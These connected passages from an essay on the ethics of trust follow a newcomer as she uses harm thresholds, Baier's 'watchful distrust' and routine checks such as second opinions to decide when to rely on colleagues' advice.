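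The newcomer can also check whether her decision changes when she alters her guesses. Suppose she thinks there is a 9% chance of harm. If *H* is 9, she should tell the joke. If *H* is 18, the threshold falls to about 5% and she shouldn't. So if she isn't sure how much the joke would hurt, she can't rely on the first result. When two equally sensible guesses lead to opposite decisions, and she would lose only a laugh by staying silent, she has a good reason not to tell the joke.

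The sceptic is still right about some people. A man who thinks women exaggerate could use each of these tests and still end up in one of Nguyen's runaway echo chambers. He would do better to test the advisers he likes as severely as the ones he doesn't, and to find out what happened to people who ignored the warnings he dismissed. If his prejudice distorts that evidence too, no method he applies by himself will correct the error, and relying on his own opinion would be no safer.

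### The cost of suspicion

The tests may also seem insulting. Most colleagues don't want anyone to suffer, and Ross, if he is innocent, would be hurt to learn that the newcomer had been estimating the chance that he was an enemy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust notes that the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust him, and that refusing to be vulnerable can prevent trust from arising. The newcomer might also never get anything done. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, without trust, people could achieve few of their goals and would know very little.

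Baier thinks that trusting someone is rational when there is no reason to suspect strong motives that conflict with what one is trusting them to do. When she lets a plumber into her basement, for example, she takes his skill and lack of ill will for granted, and it doesn't occur to her to make him promise not to plant explosives. But she also defends "watchful distrust" for people who have been exploited. Pawar writes in *Trusting Others* that, on Baier's view, an adequate moral theory needs both appropriate trust and a selective refusal to trust.

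The threshold helps the newcomer decide when a source's possible hostility is worth investigating. If she wants to know whether she may borrow Dana's mug, and a wrong answer would do about as much harm as a right one would do good, she can borrow it as long as the chance of harm is below 50%. Starting from the same 30% chance of harm, she can rely on Ross's clearance even if there is a 30% chance that he is hostile, so she needn't investigate him. If she can't learn more by Friday, she can still decide by comparing her best estimate with the threshold. Doing nothing is an option with its own downsides, and she shouldn't choose it merely because she is uncertain.

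The newcomer can avoid much of the insult by taking precautions routinely. Patients seldom offend a surgeon by getting a second opinion, because people do it even with surgeons they admire. If she always asks two people before mentioning someone's private life in a speech, Ross has no reason to take it personally. She should make an extra check because the question is serious or the adviser has a known conflict of interest, not because of the adviser's accent or manner. Otherwise she will put most of the burden of being checked on people whom others already disbelieve.

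The newcomer can also apply Baier's test to her own precautions. Her two-person rule would work just as well if she told Ross about it. But a trick question whose answer she already knows works only while he is unaware of the trick, and he would probably resent it if he found out. She should save such questions for an adviser she has particular reason to fear, on a matter serious enough to justify treating a possible friend that way.
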